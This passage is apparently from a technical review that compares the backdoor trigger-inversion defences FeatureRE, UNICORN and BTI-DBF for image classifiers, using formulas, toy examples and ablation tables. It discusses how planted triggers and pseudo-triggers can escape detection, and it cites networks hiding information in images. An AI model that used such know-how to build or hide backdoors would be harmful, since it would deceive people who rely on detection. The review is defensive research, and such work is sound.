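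Both limits are penalties during the search, and the final test does not check them again. Even so, they appear to matter. Wang and colleagues varied one limit at a time on 20 input-aware and 20 clean models:

| Limit | Setting | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| Image | 0.15 (default) | 19 | 1 |
| Image | 0.35 | 20 | 3 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 17 | 1 |
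| Spread | 0.25 (default) | 19 | 1 |
| Spread | 0.50 | 19 | 2 |
| Mask | 3% | 17 | 0 |
| Mask | 5% (default) | 19 | 1 |
| Mask | 10% | 19 | 2 |

Accuracy stays between 90% and 95% throughout, so the method does not depend on exact settings, at least within these ranges. Looser limits produce a few more false alarms, as expected from the argument about clean models.

These counts also reflect the final filter, which comes from the published version of EX-RAY, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022). The filter finds the features that distinguish real source-class images from real target-class images, then the features that distinguish source-class images with the inverted trigger from those without it. If the two sets of features largely overlap, or if each can substitute for the other, the filter treats the trigger as natural and discards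 it.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on ABS's results for the second TrojAI round. In the search for filter triggers, the filter cut the number of clean models flagged from 293 to 32 (out of 552), but it also cut the number of backdoored models found from 260 to 204 (out of 276). The filter detects triggers made from the natural differences between two classes, so an adversarial perturbation that acts through other features could still look like a planted trigger.

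Wang and colleagues do not report FeatureRE's results without the filter, so it is unclear how many false alarms the three limits prevent on their own. When a competing team later tested the complete method, it produced more false alarms and missed more backdoors than in its designers' tests. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that FeatureRE flagged 5 of 20 clean DenseNet121 models, 3 of 20 clean VGG16 models and 2 of 20 clean ResNet-18 models.

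## Can one search cover triggers planted in different image representations?

FeatureRE lets a U-Net alter the image in almost any way and uses internal features to recognise the backdoor. UNICORN, by largely the same team, returns to the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to a different representation of the image. A filter may change every pixel's red, green and blue values by different amounts but change its saturation in a very simple way. If the search can find a representation in which the trigger is simple, one mask and one pattern may again be enough.

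### A mask and a pattern in another representation

Wang and colleagues define a trigger with a function φ, which converts an image to another representation, and a function φ⁻¹, which converts it back, so that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. The triggered image is

T(x) = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t )

The attacker converts the image, overwrites part of the result with a fixed pattern, and converts it back. If the conversion φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula Neural Cleanse uses.

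Take a filter that sets the saturation of every pixel to 0.5. Hue-saturation-value form, or HSV, describes a colour by its position on the colour wheel (hue), the gap between its largest and smallest RGB values divided by the largest (saturation), and the largest RGB value itself (value). The filter has this effect on two pixels:

| Pixel | RGB before | HSV before | HSV after | RGB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
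| Red | 200, 50, 50 | 0°, 0.75, 200 | 0°, 0.5, 200 | 200, 100, 100 |
| Pale cyan | 150, 200, 200 | 180°, 0.25, 200 | 180°, 0.5, 200 | 100, 200, 200 |

In RGB, the filter adds 50 to the green and blue of the first pixel and subtracts 50 from the red of the second. This widens the difference between their red values from 50 to 100, which blending with a fixed pattern cannot do. In HSV, the same filter replaces saturation with a constant. The mask is 1 for saturation and 0 for hue and value, and the pattern is 0.5 everywhere.

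This mask covers a third of the representation, or 1,024 of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 image. UNICORN's default limit is 10%, so the search could not return this solution even if it found HSV. If the limit applies to the sum of the mask's entries, as in Neural Cleanse, a mask of just under 0.3 on every saturation value would fit. That would lower the red pixel's saturation from 0.75 to only about 0.675. The search would succeed only if the backdoor responded to this weaker filter, or if the search found another representation in which a smaller mask works.

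### The four spaces

Wang and colleagues sort triggers by the representation in which the attacker plants them, and tested eight attacks from four such spaces.

| Space | Attacks tested | What the trigger alters |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Patch, blended, sinusoidal | Pixel values directly |
| Signal | 1977, Kelvin and Moon filters | The image as a signal, through a processing filter |
| Feature | WaNet | An abstract property, the image's geometry |
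| Numerical | BppAttack | The precision of the stored numbers |

They write φ out only for pixel space, where it changes nothing. If we ignore dithering, a suitable φ for colour rounding is easy to construct. It splits each value into the nearest permitted level and a remainder, and the trigger then sets the remainder to 0. For example, φ splits 102 into 98.7 and 3.3, and the trigger leaves 98.7. This construction doesn't work with dithering, which passes each remainder on to neighbouring pixels.

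A trigger can be in pixel space without fitting the mask-and-pattern formula. For example, the sinusoidal stripe attack adds stripes to the image instead of blending them in. No mask and pattern can add the same amount to every possible pixel value, because any mask above 0 also shrinks the differences between images.

### How the search works

A defender doesn't know which φ the attacker used, so UNICORN learns one. A U-Net called *P* stands in for φ, and a second one with the same design, *Q*, stands in for φ⁻¹. For each class *c*, the search solves

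minimise over P, Q, m, t and m′:  L( f(T(x)), c ),  where T(x) = Q( (1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t )

The second mask, *m′*, selects internal features of the classifier. The loss applies to the whole network's output on the altered images, a check that FeatureRE's search lacks.

Four limits restrict the solution:

| Limit | What it requires | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Q(P(x)) is close to the original image | Difference below 0.01 |
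| Mask size | The trigger overwrites a small part of the representation | Below 10% |
| Visual similarity | The altered image looks like the original | SSIM above 0.85 |
| Disentanglement | Backdoor features lead to the target class whatever else is in the picture | Loss below 0.5 |

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, and is 1 for identical images. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit on SSIM, the content of the altered images became hard to recognise. The search enforces each limit with a penalty that applies while the solution breaks the limit and, by default, drops to zero once it is met.

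The disentanglement limit rests on nearly the same observation about activations as FeatureRE. UNICORN computes it as follows:

1. Apply the candidate trigger to an image *x* and compute its features, g(T(x)).
2. Keep the features that *m′* selects, by default at most 10% of them. These are the suspected backdoor features.
3. Take a different clean image, *x′*, and keep the features that *m′* does not select.
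4. Join the two parts into one vector and pass it to the classification head.
5. Increase the penalty if the head does not choose the target class, and keep *m′* small.

As a formula, the classification part is

L( h( m′ ⊙ g(T(x)) + (1 − m′) ⊙ g(x′) ), c )

A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target class.

The four-neuron model from the previous section, where the score for "ship" is the sum of neurons 3 and 4, shows what this limit can reject. The planted trigger gives the dog picture the features (4, 1, 0, 8.9). Replacing the clean cat's fourth feature with this 8.9 gives (1, 6, 1, 8.9), and "ship" wins by 9.9 to 6.

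Now suppose an adversarial perturbation gives the dog picture the features (1, 1, 3, 0). The model also labels this picture "ship", by 3 to 1, but mainly because the perturbation suppressed the dog neuron. Moving neuron 3's value into the clean cat's features gives (1, 6, 3, 0), which the model still labels "cat", by 6 to 3, because the value is too small to override the cat's features.

To check that planted triggers pass such a test, Wang and colleagues took the backdoor features of a ResNet-18 model with a patch trigger and combined them with the benign features of 100 random clean images. The model predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. They report this experiment only for a patch, the trigger that least needs a new representation.

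### How often the inverted triggers work

The main experiments cover eight attacks on 11 combinations of network and dataset. Eight of the combinations use CIFAR-10, and three use a 200-class subset of ImageNet. UNICORN had ten clean images per class. The table gives the inverted trigger's success rate on images the search had not used.

| Planted trigger | Average | Lowest | Network with the lowest rate |
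|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.7% | 92.45% | DenseNet169, ImageNet |
| Blended | 95.7% | 87.75% | DenseNet169, ImageNet |
| Sinusoidal | 95.7% | 85.50% | DenseNet169, ImageNet |
| 1977 filter | 96.3% | 92.42% | EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 |
| Kelvin filter | 97.0% | 93.59% | InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 |
| Moon filter | 96.3% | 91.41% | EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 |
| WaNet | 95.6% | 84.45% | Wide-ResNet34, CIFAR-10 |
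| BppAttack | 93.9% | 82.29% | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 |

The overall average that Wang and colleagues report, 95.60%, gives each of the four spaces equal weight. Counting all 88 results equally gives 96.0%.

On ResNet-18, UNICORN averaged at least 94.57% on filters, WaNet and BppAttack, while the older searches averaged between 49% and 74%. Its advantage was smaller on patches, where it averaged 99.61% and Neural Cleanse averaged 92.40%. UNICORN flags a model if the inverted trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images, but the rate for the true target class was below 90% in five of the 88 cases.

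For patches, the inverted trigger also looked like the planted one. In an ImageNet model, both were yellow and appeared in the same corner. For filters, warping and quantization, the search returned changes to the whole picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are not exact copies and explain that a backdoor also responds to triggers similar to the planted one. That explanation is less convincing for WaNet, whose training teaches the model to ignore similar warps.

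An adapted version of UNICORN also works on encoders, which have no classes to search. Instead of a target class, it uses one reference picture and searches for a trigger that makes the features of altered images resemble that picture's features. In classifiers built on the encoder, the inverted triggers worked on 97.01% of images on average, compared with 97.87% for the planted ones. The planted trigger was a white square, so this result does not show whether the method can handle complex triggers in encoders.

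### Why would removing a limit make the trigger less successful?

Wang and colleagues repeated the search on EfficientNet-B0 without the disentanglement limit.

| Planted trigger | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.95% | 68.08% |
| Blended | 97.89% | 64.64% |
| Sinusoidal | 95.99% | 68.78% |
| 1977 filter | 92.42% | 63.20% |
| Kelvin filter | 95.54% | 55.42% |
| Moon filter | 91.41% | 70.50% |
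| WaNet | 85.93% | 58.82% |
| BppAttack | 95.89% | 70.54% |

The paper puts the fall in the average at 94.25% to 64.56%, although the eight figures without the limit average 65.0%.

This seems strange at first, because any solution that meets the limit is still available without it, so an ideal unrestricted search should do at least as well on the images it uses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted search finds only general transformations. That would explain why such a trigger might look wrong, but not why it should fail on a third of new images.

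Overfitting is the most likely reason. Two U-Nets have far more adjustable weights than 100 clean images can constrain, so they can learn changes that push just those images into the target class. The disentanglement limit makes this harder, because the features from each altered image must also produce the target class when combined with the benign features of other images. With 100 images there are 9,900 ordered pairs. A change that barely gets one dog picture classified as "ship" fails on many of these pairs, while the features of a planted trigger easily meet the requirement.

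The optimizer might also get stuck more often without the extra guidance. The success rate on the 100 search images would help settle this, but the ablation gives only the rate on new images, which was 65%. A rate close to 100% on the search images would mean the search overfitted, while a rate of about 65% would mean it failed to find a good solution.

The search needs both the disentanglement limit and the flexible representation. On the 1977 filter in ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse with the limit added still scored 26 percentage points below UNICORN's 96.54%.

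### The definition excludes very little

Wang and colleagues say their definition can describe triggers in all four spaces, but how general it is depends on what "invertible" means.

On the strict reading, φ and φ⁻¹ undo each other in both directions, even on representations that the trigger has altered. This reading excludes some real triggers. Fu and colleagues' filter that swaps black and white restores the original picture when applied twice, but blending with a fixed pattern can't do that, because each application moves the representation closer to the pattern. Warps also don't fit a mask of zeros and ones. Such a mask overwrites the same numbers each time, so applying it again changes nothing, whereas a second half-pixel shift turns the row 15, 25, 35, 40 into 20, 30, 37.5, 40.

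UNICORN's search enforces only the weaker condition that applying P and then Q to a clean image approximately recovers it, Q(P(x)) ≈ x. If "invertible" means only this, every possible image change fits the definition. Suppose φ appends a 0 to the image and the trigger changes that 0 to 1. Suppose also that φ⁻¹ returns the image unchanged when the appended number is 0 and applies any change we choose when it is 1. Clean images are then recovered exactly, and the mask covers only the appended number.

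The two U-Nets could learn something close to this. *P* could copy the picture but reserve a corner pixel as the switch, and *Q* could fill in that pixel from its neighbours. When the pattern appears in the corner, *Q* could add a different adversarial perturbation to each picture. The mask would be tiny and the reconstruction nearly perfect, but the "representation" would just be the original image.

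Two networks trained together can learn to hide information in the images one passes to the other. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked plain grey on the map. The first network had hidden the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues could also make the second network produce an aerial photograph of their choice from almost any map by adding an invisible signal to the map.

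CycleGAN's training encouraged it to hide information by also requiring the intermediate picture to look like a map. UNICORN places no such requirement on *P*, so information does not need to be hidden. But the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction reveals little about what the intermediate representation contains, and that the second network can react strongly to a tiny change in it. Chu and colleagues warn that losses built from several networks in sequence are prone to this, since one network can exploit another's weakness to adversarial examples. UNICORN uses three networks in sequence: *P*, *Q* and the classifier under inspection.

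### Which limits steer the search towards the planted trigger?

Since the formula can describe almost any change, the limits have to separate a planted trigger from an adversarial perturbation. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the internal features are under the inverted and planted triggers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. These are some of the results for EfficientNet-B0, with one limit changed at a time:

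| Setting | Patch | 1977 filter | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defaults | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Reconstruction limit of 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| SSIM limit of 0.65 instead of 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mask limit of 20% instead of 10% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mask limit of 1% instead of 10% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Disentanglement limit of 10 instead of 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

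A value such as 0.69 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two images that a network puts in the same class will usually share some features. The last row provides a rough baseline. Its loss limit of 10 lets the target class's probability fall below one in 20,000, so the disentanglement limit hardly restricts the search. The values at the default setting are 0.25 to 0.32 higher, which is good evidence that the limit draws the search towards the planted trigger's features.

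Loosening the reconstruction limit tenfold lowers the result by only 0.04 to 0.08. Invertibility is central to the definition, but within this range it contributes much less than disentanglement does.

Similarity was highest with a mask limit of about 10%, even for triggers that alter the whole picture, and it fell again at 20%. This could mean that the search finds compact representations of large triggers. It could also mean that *m* is mainly a switch for *Q*, and that a moderate size happens to be easiest to train.

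Clean models are a more direct test, because a search that only finds adversarial perturbations should succeed on them too. Wang and colleagues ran UNICORN on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three attacks on ResNet-18.

| Planted trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95.0% |
| 1977 filter | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 97.5% |
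| WaNet | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 92.5% |

In 19 of the 20 clean models, none of the ten classes had an inverted trigger that worked on more than 90% of images. The limits separated backdoors from ordinary weaknesses in these models.

When Xu and colleagues ran UNICORN for comparison with their own method, BAN, its default settings produced triggers that worked on every model, including clean ones. They had to retune the limits and chose a mask limit of 1%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that was the mask limit at which the inverted trigger's features least resembled the planted trigger's. The two teams used different models, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a defender may have to accept less accurate trigger recovery to reduce false alarms. The right balance is hard to find with one suspicious model and no clean ones to calibrate on. Reese and colleagues list the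 need for careful tuning among the general limitations of trigger inversion.

### Input-aware triggers and the choice of class

The main tests include no input-aware or ISSBA triggers, which would be the hardest to find with a search for one mask and one pattern. *Q* could in principle compute such a trigger from the rest of the image, much as the attacker's network does, but the search might not find it.

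Xu and colleagues, a separate team, tested UNICORN on input-aware models while developing BTI-DBF. On CIFAR-10, UNICORN identified the right target class in 18% of runs, compared with 10% for guessing. The feature distance between images with UNICORN's triggers and images with the planted trigger was 0.09, the same as for Neural Cleanse. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the features also shows the two groups well apart, although t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups.

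In the BAN experiments, UNICORN flagged 11 of 20 input-aware ResNet-18 models, but it also flagged 6 of 20 clean ones. It flagged 17 of 20 input-aware VGG16 models and 16 of 20 input-aware DenseNet121 models. As with DISTIL, detection can succeed even when the search does not find the right class.

The same gap between finding a working trigger and identifying the target class appears with BppAttack. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' inverted trigger worked on 99.33% of images, but in the BTI-DBF tests UNICORN identified the target class in only 34% of runs. Differences in training or settings may explain part of the gap. But both results could hold for the same model if the search also finds highly successful triggers for classes the attacker never chose. A high success rate for the true target would then do little to help the defender distinguish it from the other nine classes.

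## Does separating out the benign features first make inversion more reliable?

FeatureRE and UNICORN both start from a suspected target class and look for a trigger and backdoor features that fit it. BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features) finds the benign features first. Xu and colleagues point out that the defender has no examples of backdoor features but does have clean, correctly labelled images, which show the benign features directly. The defender can therefore find the features that are enough to classify clean images and treat the rest as suspect. This takes one search for the whole model instead of one per class, and it needs no formula for the trigger.

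### Finding the features that clean images need

BTI-DBF first looks for a mask *m* with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. FeatureRE's mask selected backdoor features, but this one selects benign features. With *g* as the feature extractor, *h* as the classification head and *y* as the correct label, the search solves

minimise over m:  L( h( g(x) ⊙ m ), y ) − L( h( g(x) ⊙ (1 − m) ), y ),  averaged over the clean images

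The first loss is low when the kept features classify the image correctly. The second is subtracted, so the total is lower when the remaining features misclassify it. The defender does not have to decide in advance how many features to keep.

The four-neuron model from the section on FeatureRE shows how this works if neuron 4, which responds strongly to the trigger, also has a faint activation of 1 on clean images. Neurons 1 and 2 again give the scores for "dog" and "cat", and neurons 3 and 4 add up to the score for "ship", the target class. A clean dog has the features (5, 1, 0, 1), a clean cat (1, 6, 1, 1) and a clean ship (0, 1, 5, 1). The table gives the average losses over these three images.

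| Mask | Loss on kept features | Loss on the remainder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0): leave out neuron 4 | 0.02 | 1.22 | −1.20 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1): keep everything | 0.02 | 1.10 | −1.08 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1): keep only neuron 4 | 1.22 | 0.02 | +1.20 |

The first mask has the lowest total. Neuron 4 alone predicts "ship" for every image, which is right for the ship but wrong for the dog and the cat, so leaving it in the remainder raises the second loss. The mask that keeps every neuron has a total quite close to this, because an empty remainder cannot classify anything either.

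If neuron 4 were silent on clean images, its mask value would not affect either loss, so the search would not change it. Because Xu and colleagues start every mask value at 0, a silent feature would stay in the suspect part.

The mask can also split a feature between the two parts. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, the BTI-DBF team say that this lets the method handle features that serve both purposes, whereas a mask of zeros and ones would assign each neuron to one side.

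### Changing only the suspect features

In the second step, a U-Net *G* learns to turn each clean image into a triggered one. The mask is now fixed, and the search solves

minimise over G:  ‖ ( g(x) − g(G(x)) ) ⊙ m ‖ − ‖ ( g(x) − g(G(x)) ) ⊙ (1 − m) ‖,  with ‖ x − G(x) ‖ ≤ τ

The first term keeps the benign features of the altered image close to those of the original. The second pushes the suspect features as far from the original's as possible. The limit τ, 0.3 by default, caps how much the image itself can change. Whenever the U-Net exceeds this limit, the algorithm ignores the feature terms and only reduces the pixel change until it is back within the limit.

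Neither step uses a target class or requires the label to change. The defender finds the target class afterwards by running the altered images through the model and taking the class it predicts most often.

The next table gives the value of the second formula for four ways of altering the clean dog. Lower values are better. The last two columns show the values if the first step fails and returns a mask of all zeros or all ones.

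| Change to the dog image | New features | Model's label | Mask (1, 1, 1, 0) | All zeros | All ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1, 0, 1) | Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fade the dog | (2, 1, 0, 1) | Dog | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Add ship features | (5, 1, 8, 1) | Ship | +8 | −8 | +8 |
| Add the trigger | (5, 1, 0, 9) | Ship | −8 | −8 | +8 |

With the right mask, only the trigger improves the objective. An adversarial perturbation that imitates a ship also changes the label, but the first term penalizes it because it works through benign features. If the mask is all zeros, the objective doesn't favor the trigger over the imitation ship. If the mask is all ones, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged.

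### How much the separation step contributes

Xu and colleagues tested the separation step by removing it. They set the mask to zero, so the U-Net pushed all features apart, and repeated the inversion on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would identify the target class in 10% of runs.

| Planted trigger | Target identified, no separation | Target identified, with separation | Feature distance, no separation | Feature distance, with separation |
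|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68% | 100% | 8.33 | 7.81 |
| Blended | 42% | 100% | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| WaNet | 24% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Input-aware | 22% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Clean-label | 58% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| BppAttack | 44% | 98% | 10.34 | 6.38 |

Adding the mask takes the method from little better than guessing on WaNet and input-aware triggers to finding the target every time, and it brings the altered images much closer to the truly triggered ones. The test does not show whether the mask has to pick out the right features. Removing the mask means setting it to zeros, which lets every feature change, while the learned mask holds most of them in place. That restriction might help by itself. Testing a random mask of the same size would have separated the two explanations.

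The blended trigger is the only one for which separation increased the feature distance. Other evidence suggests that BTI-DBF recovers this trigger poorly. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and found that it recovered a patch well, but its version of a blended trigger differed significantly from the planted one. Three of these researchers also worked on BTI-DBF, although *REFINE* proposes a competing defence that does not use inversion. They warn that inversion can return "pseudo-triggers", which exploit a model's weakness to adversarial perturbations and leave the backdoor largely untouched.

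The choice of layer matters far more for BTI-DBF than it did for FeatureRE. The table shows how often BTI-DBF identified the target when Xu and colleagues split ResNet-18 at different convolutional layers.

| Planted trigger | 11th layer | 13th | 15th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| WaNet | 20% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 32% | 8% | 16% | 100% |
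| BppAttack | 26% | 78% | 44% | 98% |

For input-aware triggers, the method performs close to chance until the last convolutional layer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs more layers to learn complicated triggers. If so, the method would have trouble with an attacker's network that finishes separating benign and backdoor features even later, or never does.

The method worked best with the pixel limit τ between 0.2 and 0.3, and target identification could get worse outside that range. A defender can't tune τ by checking whether the target was identified correctly, because that requires knowing the target class.

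### What it costs to run

BTI-DBF saves time by searching once for all classes, while the other methods repeat their search for each class. It took about 60 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, more than 20 times faster than UNICORN and more than three times faster than the quickest of the other four methods that Xu and colleagues timed. The advantage should grow with the number of classes.

Larger images still take longer. Xu, Liu and colleagues, a separate team that developed BAN, timed BTI-DBF at 77 seconds on CIFAR-10 and, without a pre-training step, about 97 minutes on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. They estimated that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours for the same 200-class model, at over two hours per class.

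### It names a target class even for a clean model

BTI-DBF takes the most frequently predicted class as the backdoor target, so it identifies a target even when the model has no backdoor. To test it as a detector, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, therefore had to add a decision rule. Their lenient rule flagged a CIFAR-10 model if it assigned more than 10% of the altered images to one class. This rule flagged every clean model in every run.

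Their strict rule, which required all the altered images to go to a single class, still flagged clean models in 60% of runs. In those runs, the U-Net had found a change that sent every image to the same class. The rule also missed most real backdoors. For patches that the attacker had put on only 0.1% of the training images, detection accuracy fell from 72% to 12%.

The BAN team got fewer false alarms when they ran BTI-DBF on clean ResNet-18 models. They flagged none of the 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, but three of the ten trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The two teams trained their models differently and may have used different decision rules, so the false alarm rate remains uncertain.

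### A mask that fills with ones

The first formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. The BAN paper argues that the search can therefore fill the mask with ones, which keeps every feature and leaves the remainder empty. The kept features then classify clean images as well as the original model does. The remainder fails to classify them, as required, but only because it is empty.

The reported losses fit this explanation. If every feature is zero, the classification head has nothing to go on and gives all ten classes nearly the same probability, 0.1. The loss is then

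−ln(0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

In BAN's ResNet-18 models, a full mask over the last convolutional layer has a size of 8,192. The mask for a patch backdoor had a size of 8,054 and left a remainder with a loss of 2.17. For a blended trigger, the size was 8,118 and the loss 2.22. In both cases the remainder holds less than 2% of the full mask's size and performs about as badly as an empty one.

In the four-neuron example, a full mask scored −1.08, worse than the −1.20 for the mask that left out the trigger neuron. But if the backdoor features are barely active on clean images, the difference is small, and the search can easily miss it and settle on a full mask. The second step then has almost nothing to push apart, so the best it can do is return the images nearly unchanged.

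The BAN team's remedy is to add a penalty on the size of the mask, much as Neural Cleanse does for pixels:

minimise over m:  L( h( g(x) ⊙ m ), y ) − L( h( g(x) ⊙ (1 − m) ), y ) + λ |m|

They ran BTI-DBF with and without the penalty on 20 backdoored models per attack. The table's mask sizes and losses come from their separate analysis of the features.

| Planted trigger | Models flagged, no penalty | Models flagged, penalty | Mask size, no penalty | Mask size, penalty | Remainder loss, no penalty | Remainder loss, penalty |
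|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 25% | 90% | 8,054 | 2,259 | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Blended | 0% | 100% | 8,118 | 2,085 | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 35% | 90% | 7,703 | 7,401 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 95% | 100% | 7,895 | 7,899 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 100% | 100% | 7,260 | 7,148 | 2.78 | 2.80 |

Detection improved greatly for patches, blended triggers and WaNet, and neither version flagged any of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. On other networks, the repaired version wrongly flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 models and 3 of 20 clean DenseNet121 models. On Tiny ImageNet, the penalty raised the number of WaNet models flagged only from four to six out of ten.

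The improvement for patches and blended triggers is hard to explain by better separation. With the penalty, the remainder has a loss of only 0.26 or 0.20, so it classifies clean images well, although the first step was supposed to produce a remainder that can't. Networks spread much of the information about a class across many features, and a smaller mask leaves enough of these in the remainder to recognise the image. The penalty probably helps because it gives the U-Net something to change, even though benign features are mixed in with the suspect ones.

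The weight of the penalty is also delicate. In an example on CIFAR-10, the BAN team increased λ in steps of 0.1:

| λ | Mask size | Loss on kept features | Loss on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,189 | 0.27 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 8,131 | 0.27 | 2.29 |
| 0.7 | 7,898 | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 597 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.33 | 0.28 |

As the setting rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the mask shrinks from nearly full to nearly empty, and the supposedly suspect features begin to classify images better than the supposedly benign ones. BAN uses 0.75, which is inside this range. A defender can at least choose the setting by watching the size of the mask, without knowing whether there is a backdoor.

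### Are some backdoor features more "prominent"?

The BAN team argue from these figures that the newer inversion methods depend on backdoor features being "prominent", meaning easy to tell apart from benign ones. In their view, WaNet, input-aware and BppAttack models have prominent backdoor features, while patch and blended backdoors have weak ones. This would explain why Neural Cleanse, the oldest method in their tests, found all 20 patch backdoors in ResNet-18 while FeatureRE found only 14. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) also reports a much higher loss on the remainder than on the benign features for WaNet, input-aware triggers and BppAttack.

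The mask sizes weaken this evidence. Even with the penalty, the mask is 90% full for WaNet and 96% full for input-aware triggers. The remainder loss for input-aware triggers is 2.25, slightly below the 2.30 that an empty remainder would give. If a loss of 2.17 on a nearly full mask does not show strong backdoor features in a patch model, then 2.25 does not show them in an input-aware model. Only BppAttack's loss, at about 2.8, is clearly above 2.30, so its remainder steers the model toward wrong classes.

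A nearly full mask is not necessarily a failure, though. Without the penalty, BTI-DBF flagged 95% of the input-aware models but only 35% of the WaNet ones, even though the mask shown for WaNet was less full. The size is the sum of the mask values, so it doesn't show how they are distributed. A size of 7,895 could mean that the mask leaves out 297 features completely, which would give the U-Net plenty of features to change. It could also mean that every feature has a value of about 0.96, in which case the U-Net's best solution would be to change nothing. If the backdoor features are inactive on clean images, even a perfect separation would produce a remainder loss near 2.30. The distribution of the mask values would help to tell these cases apart.

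The penalty shrinks the mask to about a quarter of its maximum for patches and blended triggers but hardly changes it for the other three attacks. The benign features may explain this difference. If a model stores less redundant information about each class, removing features lowers accuracy more, so the penalty shrinks the mask less. The WaNet and input-aware attackers also train their models to ignore similar triggers or triggers made for other images, which could well change how the models store benign features.

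Training clearly matters, because the same patch trigger can look weak or prominent. The BAN team varied the share of training images that carried it:

| Training images with the patch | Benign accuracy | Loss on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.48% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 93.37% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 90.98% | 2.06 |
| 20% | 89.34% | 2.43 |
| 50% | 77.83% | 4.27 |

The jump at 10% could be another case of a mask suddenly filling up. But from 20% onwards the loss exceeds 2.30, so the remainder must be pushing images towards wrong classes. The trigger stayed the same throughout, so "prominent" describes a particular trained model better than it describes a type of trigger.

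Yang and colleagues measured separation in another way. They learned a separate mask for each class, because the features that identify a ship are not those that identify a dog. They then compared the features of triggered images with the target class's own features, using cosine similarity. As a baseline, they compared clean images of the target class with one another. These are the results for the last convolutional layer on CIFAR-10:

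| Planted trigger | Triggered images and target class | Target class with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Blended | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Input-aware | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Clean-label | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BppAttack | 0.63 | 0.73 |

On this measure, images with input-aware and BppAttack triggers resemble real members of the target class most closely, and images with patches resemble them less. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the BAN team's. The two measures are not equivalent, since a trigger can both produce a strong signal of its own and activate the target class's normal features. Yang and colleagues also used a slightly different network for WaNet, input-aware triggers and BppAttack than for patches and blended triggers.

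A reviewer of the BTI-DBF paper raised the more basic objection that separation may fail altogether, for example in a compact model or with a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a faint chessboard pattern. Another reviewer pointed to the composite attack, which builds its trigger from benign features. The reply reported that unlearning both backdoors with BTI-DBF's generated images cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for the chessboard and from 97.10% to 1.88% for the composite attack. These are good results for the repair, but they do not directly measure whether the mask separated the features. The repair also repeats the inversion five times as the model changes, which gives it several chances to find something useful.

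BTI-DBF was much less reliable when Yang and colleagues trained backdoors more weakly, poisoning as few images as they could while keeping the attack success rate at about 90%. They counted a detection as correct only if the method also named the right target class. Since the lenient rule flagged every model, their figures are in effect target identification rates. BTI-DBF scored 72% on patches and 100% on blended patches, but 34% on WaNet, 32% on input-aware triggers and 6% on BppAttack, compared with 98% to 100% for all five attacks in its designers' tests.

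## Can a backdoor be detected without reconstructing its trigger as an image?

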